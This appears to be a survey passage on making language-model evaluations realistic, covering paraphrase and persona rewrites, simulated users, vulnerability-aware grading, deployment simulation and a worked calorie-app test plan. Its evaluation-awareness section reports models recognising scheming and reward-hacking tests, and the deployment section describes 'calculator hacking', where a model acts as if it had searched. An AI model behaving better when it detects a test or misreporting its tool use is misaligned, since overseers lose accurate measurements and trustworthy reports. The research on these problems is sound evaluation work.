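A benchmark question already has an answer, and that answer still applies if a rewrite keeps the meaning. Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Say It Another Way*, developed a method called AUGMENT for making such rewrites:

1. Choose one way in which people's language varies. The study used prepositions, synonyms, active or passive voice, formal style, and African American English.
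2. Write rules for that change, give examples from linguistic research, and forbid other edits.
3. Have GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 each write up to five versions, with the best first.
4. Use software to check that each version follows the rules, sounds natural and keeps the meaning.
5. Use the first version that passes all three checks, or the original if none does.

Three people judged 4,452 paraphrases to see how well the automatic checks worked. They approved 93% of the formal rewrites that the checks had accepted, but only 67% of the synonym rewrites and 43% of the changes between active and passive voice. They often disagreed with each other about synonyms, and none was an expert in African American English.

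The researchers used the method on nine open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Averaged over all five types of rewrite, accuracy changed by at most 1.2% of its original value on the BBQ bias test and 2.2% on MMLU. Some individual types had larger effects. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on BBQ fell 0.1% overall, but rose 1.9% with formal wording and fell 1.6% with synonyms.

The most striking results are among the least certain. Gemma 3 12B's accuracy on abstract algebra fell by nearly 12% when the questions changed between active and passive voice. But the checks were least reliable for this type of rewrite, and MMLU has only 100 abstract algebra questions, so a handful of faulty rewrites could explain much of the drop.

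The naturalness check could also make the prompts less realistic. It compares how predictable the original and the rewrite are to a language model, so it may reject unusual phrasing that some real users produce. The rules come from linguistic research rather than chat logs, so AUGMENT can show the effect of a change in style but not how many users write that way.

### Rewriting questions as a persona

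In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) gave the rewriting model a description of a person and let it choose the style. They began with 100 short descriptions, mostly of people's jobs and interests. They then paired each description with each of 12 traits, such as "teenager" or "less than high school-educated", to make 1,200 personas.

Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B rewrote each question and its background passage as each persona might have written them. The researchers instructed the models to keep all the information, add nothing, and refuse if they weren't confident. A model then checked whether each new passage still supported the correct answer, and the researchers discarded the rewrites that failed. They also read 60 of the most extreme examples from each benchmark. For comparison, they had every question rewritten in standard American English, which helps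 separate the effect of a persona's style from the effect of rewriting.

Ten open models answered the questions, which covered reading comprehension, common sense and data-science code. Scores for the best and worst quarters of the personas differed by an average of 20%, 11% and 28% on these tasks, respectively. The paper calls these percentage points, but they are probably relative changes. Qwen3 32B, for example, went from 18% to 12% on the code questions, a drop of six points, or one third. Picking the best and worst quarters after seeing the scores also makes the gap look larger.

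Fourteen personas ranked in the bottom quarter on all three tasks for at least six of the ten models. Nine of them had less than a high school education and four were elderly. When a persona did badly with one model on the reading questions, it tended to do badly with the others too. The models may share a weakness, but they were all given the same rewritten text, so a confusing rewrite would have lowered all their scores.

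Truong and colleagues say the personas don't show how real groups of people write. The "elderly" prompts are a language model's imitation of how an elderly person writes, so the results are better for finding possible weaknesses than for measuring how well chatbots serve older people.

### Simulated users

Testing a whole conversation requires someone to reply to the model, and researchers often use another model to play the user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 people, using 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which a customer-service agent helps people with flights and shop orders. GPT-5.2 played the agent throughout.

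The researchers scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on how closely it matched people's behaviour, success rates and ratings of the agent. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's. Simulators also tended to volunteer more information than people did and complain less.

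This usually made the agent's job easier. It succeeded in up to 77.8% of tasks with simulated customers, but in only 63.6% with people. These figures come from τ-bench's automatic scoring, which people often disagreed with. Of the conversations it marked as failures, people considered 70.6% successful, and of those it marked as successes, they considered 33% failures or only partly successful.

Asking the simulator to behave more like a person didn't solve the problem. In a trial on 50 tasks, instructions based on the study's findings made some of GPT-5-mini's behaviour more realistic but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6. The human behaviour used for comparison was also somewhat artificial, because the participants were acting out written tasks.

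*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulators on coding and writing and also found large gaps between simulated and real users. In *AutoSim* (October 2026), simulated searchers wrote 37.5 words per message, while real ones wrote 12.8. But a model that imitates users poorly can still be useful as a grader. When the same simulator judged which search results were relevant, it ranked search systems much as assessments from NIST, the US standards agency, did.

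*Beyond Ideal Instruction* (2026) deliberately makes simulated conversations more difficult. It builds tasks from real requests, generates a smooth conversation for each, and then alters the user's side to imitate how real people depart from the ideal. The user's goal stays the same, so the correct outcome does too.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for a broad comparison of agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. This is much cheaper than using people for everything, and it checks the ranking, which matters most to someone choosing an agent.

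### What the grader knows about the user

Even a real prompt may not contain enough information to judge the answer. Suppose someone asks how to get in shape for a big event, and the model suggests a moderate cut in calories. That advice may be fine for a healthy 27-year-old runner but dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

Kempermann and colleagues use this example to introduce an experiment on health and financial advice. Professionals wrote profiles of people with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, illness and isolation. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered general questions without seeing the profiles. OpenAI's o3 then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once without a profile and once with one.

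The same answers averaged about 5 ("safe") when rated without a profile and about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when rated with the profile of a highly vulnerable person. Ratings rose slightly for people with low vulnerability.

No human experts checked o3's ratings, so the size of the drop is uncertain. A profile full of problems might lead a model judge to mark down even a suitable answer. Still, the example of the teenager shows why some drop is reasonable.

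Users could reveal some of these facts themselves, so the researchers tried adding one, three or five of them to the question. With five facts, the average for highly vulnerable people rose from about 3 to almost 4, but was still about a point lower than when the judge had no profile. The facts that users said they would mention and those that professionals considered most important gave similar results, because the two lists were nearly the same.

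Besides a realistic prompt, a test needs a record of the user's circumstances that the grader can see even when the model can't. A low rating then means that the answer could harm that person, but not necessarily that the model misused what it knew. The grader should therefore also record whether the model asked about the missing facts.

### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results will understate how often it misbehaves in real use. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended.

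*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) reported OpenAI's measurements of how often GPT-5.2 could recognise a test. One copy of the model read a conversation and classified it as a test or real use. The researchers also searched the reasoning of the model that had taken part in the conversation for statements that it was being tested for alignment.

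| Source of the conversation | Identified as a test when asked | Mentioned an alignment test in its reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.018% |
| Real conversations with the last reply regenerated | 5.1% | 0.007% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly pursuing other goals) | 99.99% | 26.8% |
| Tests for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring) | 100% | 1.2% |
| AIME maths problems | 99.9% | 0% |

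The model seems to have recognized most of the tests from obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions. Some of the real conversations that the model mistook for tests came from people doing school assignments or trying out the chatbot.

The AIME result suggests that awareness of being tested may be less of a problem for factual questions. The model could identify the problems as a test when asked, but it never mentioned an alignment test while solving them. It also has less reason to change its answer, since a maths problem has the same right answer in a test and in real use. The study doesn't show whether recognising a test affects answers such as calorie estimates.

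### Replaying conversations before release

The regenerated conversations in the table come from a method that OpenAI calls deployment simulation. Before releasing a model, researchers take conversations with an earlier model, cut each off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. A model grader then checks the replies for problems such as sexual content or false claims about using a tool. After the release, they repeat the measurement on real traffic to check their forecast.

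Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They included only users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and they left out temporary chats and business accounts. They removed identifying information automatically and reported only totals.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compared simulated deployment with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts as ways to predict how often problems would occur after a release. Among the problems covered by both, 13 became at least 1.5 times more or less common. Simulated deployment correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, while the difficult prompts predicted seven. The typical forecast from simulated deployment was off by a factor of 1.5.

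For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming every problem would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and acts as if it had done a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2.

Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test software and the real service, including how tools behaved, rather than from unrealistic prompts. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. In later experiments with coding agents, a second model imitated the tools' responses. When that model had access to the original conversation, the code and records of past tool use, another model could no longer distinguish its imitations from real sessions.

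Tests built from realistic prompts will probably still miss very rare failures. Each test covers only one reply, so it doesn't show how a user would respond to a mistake. The tests also rely on a model to grade the replies, and old conversations may not resemble what people ask once a new model can do more.

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's logs, but they can use WildChat, a public dataset of conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used five OpenAI models to regenerate replies to about 100,000 of its conversations. Williams and colleagues put the average error of forecasts from such public data at a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data.

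WildChat was a much poorer guide to problems linked to tools and longer tasks, for which Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger. About two thirds of the conversations they used had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. Such conversations may be close enough to real use for testing a simple question about calories, but not for testing an agent that keeps a food diary over several weeks.

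### A worked test plan

This invented plan tests the model behind a food-logging app. It starts with 200 questions about calories, covering 50 foods in four amounts each, from half a cup to four cups. A food database supplies each food's calories per gram and weight per cup.

The plan writes each question in three unit styles. For cooked white rice, one amount might be 158 g, 5.6 oz or 1 cup. It also uses three wordings:

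- Exam-style: "Estimate the energy content of 158 g of cooked white rice."
- Plain: "How many calories are in 158 g of cooked white rice?"
- Messy: "had 158g white rice (cooked) w lunch how many cals"

The messy wordings follow patterns in the app's logs, and a person checks that each one keeps the food and the amount. Running every prompt five times gives 200 × 3 × 3 × 5 = 9,000 responses. The main comparisons are:

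| Comparison | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Five runs of the same prompt | How often answers change anyway (the repeat baseline) |
| Grams and ounces, same wording | The effect of a simple unit conversion |
| Grams and cups, same wording | The effect of also having to know what a cup of the food weighs |
| Plain and messy wording, same unit | The effect of wording |
| The gap between grams and cups in each wording | Whether units matter more when the prompt is messy |
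| Four amounts of the same food | Whether estimates scale with the amount (elasticity) |

Suppose 6% of answers change between identical runs, 9% between grams and ounces, and 15% between plain and messy wording. Changing the unit then adds three percentage points to the 6% baseline, and changing the wording adds nine. To calculate the uncertainty, the developer should resample by food, keeping all the responses for each food together.

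The developer can then weight the results by real use. Suppose a sample of the app's logs, from users who agreed to this, gives the shares in brackets below. The other figures are the percentages of answers within 10% of the correct value:

| | Exam-style | Plain | Messy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grams | 92% (5% of use) | 90% (10%) | 88% (5%) |
| Ounces | 90% (2%) | 87% (5%) | 84% (3%) |
| Cups | 80% (8%) | 74% (32%) | 68% (30%) |

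A test that used only exam-style questions in grams would give a score of 92%. The simple average of all nine figures is about 84%. Weighting each figure by its share of use gives an average of about 77%, the best estimate of what these users experience.

The shares are estimates too. If 70% of 1,000 randomly chosen log entries use cups, the margin of error is about three percentage points. The logs will also contain prompts that the test doesn't cover. If a fifth of the entries give no amount, the 77% applies only to the other four fifths, and the developer needs a separate test of whether the model asks how much the person ate.
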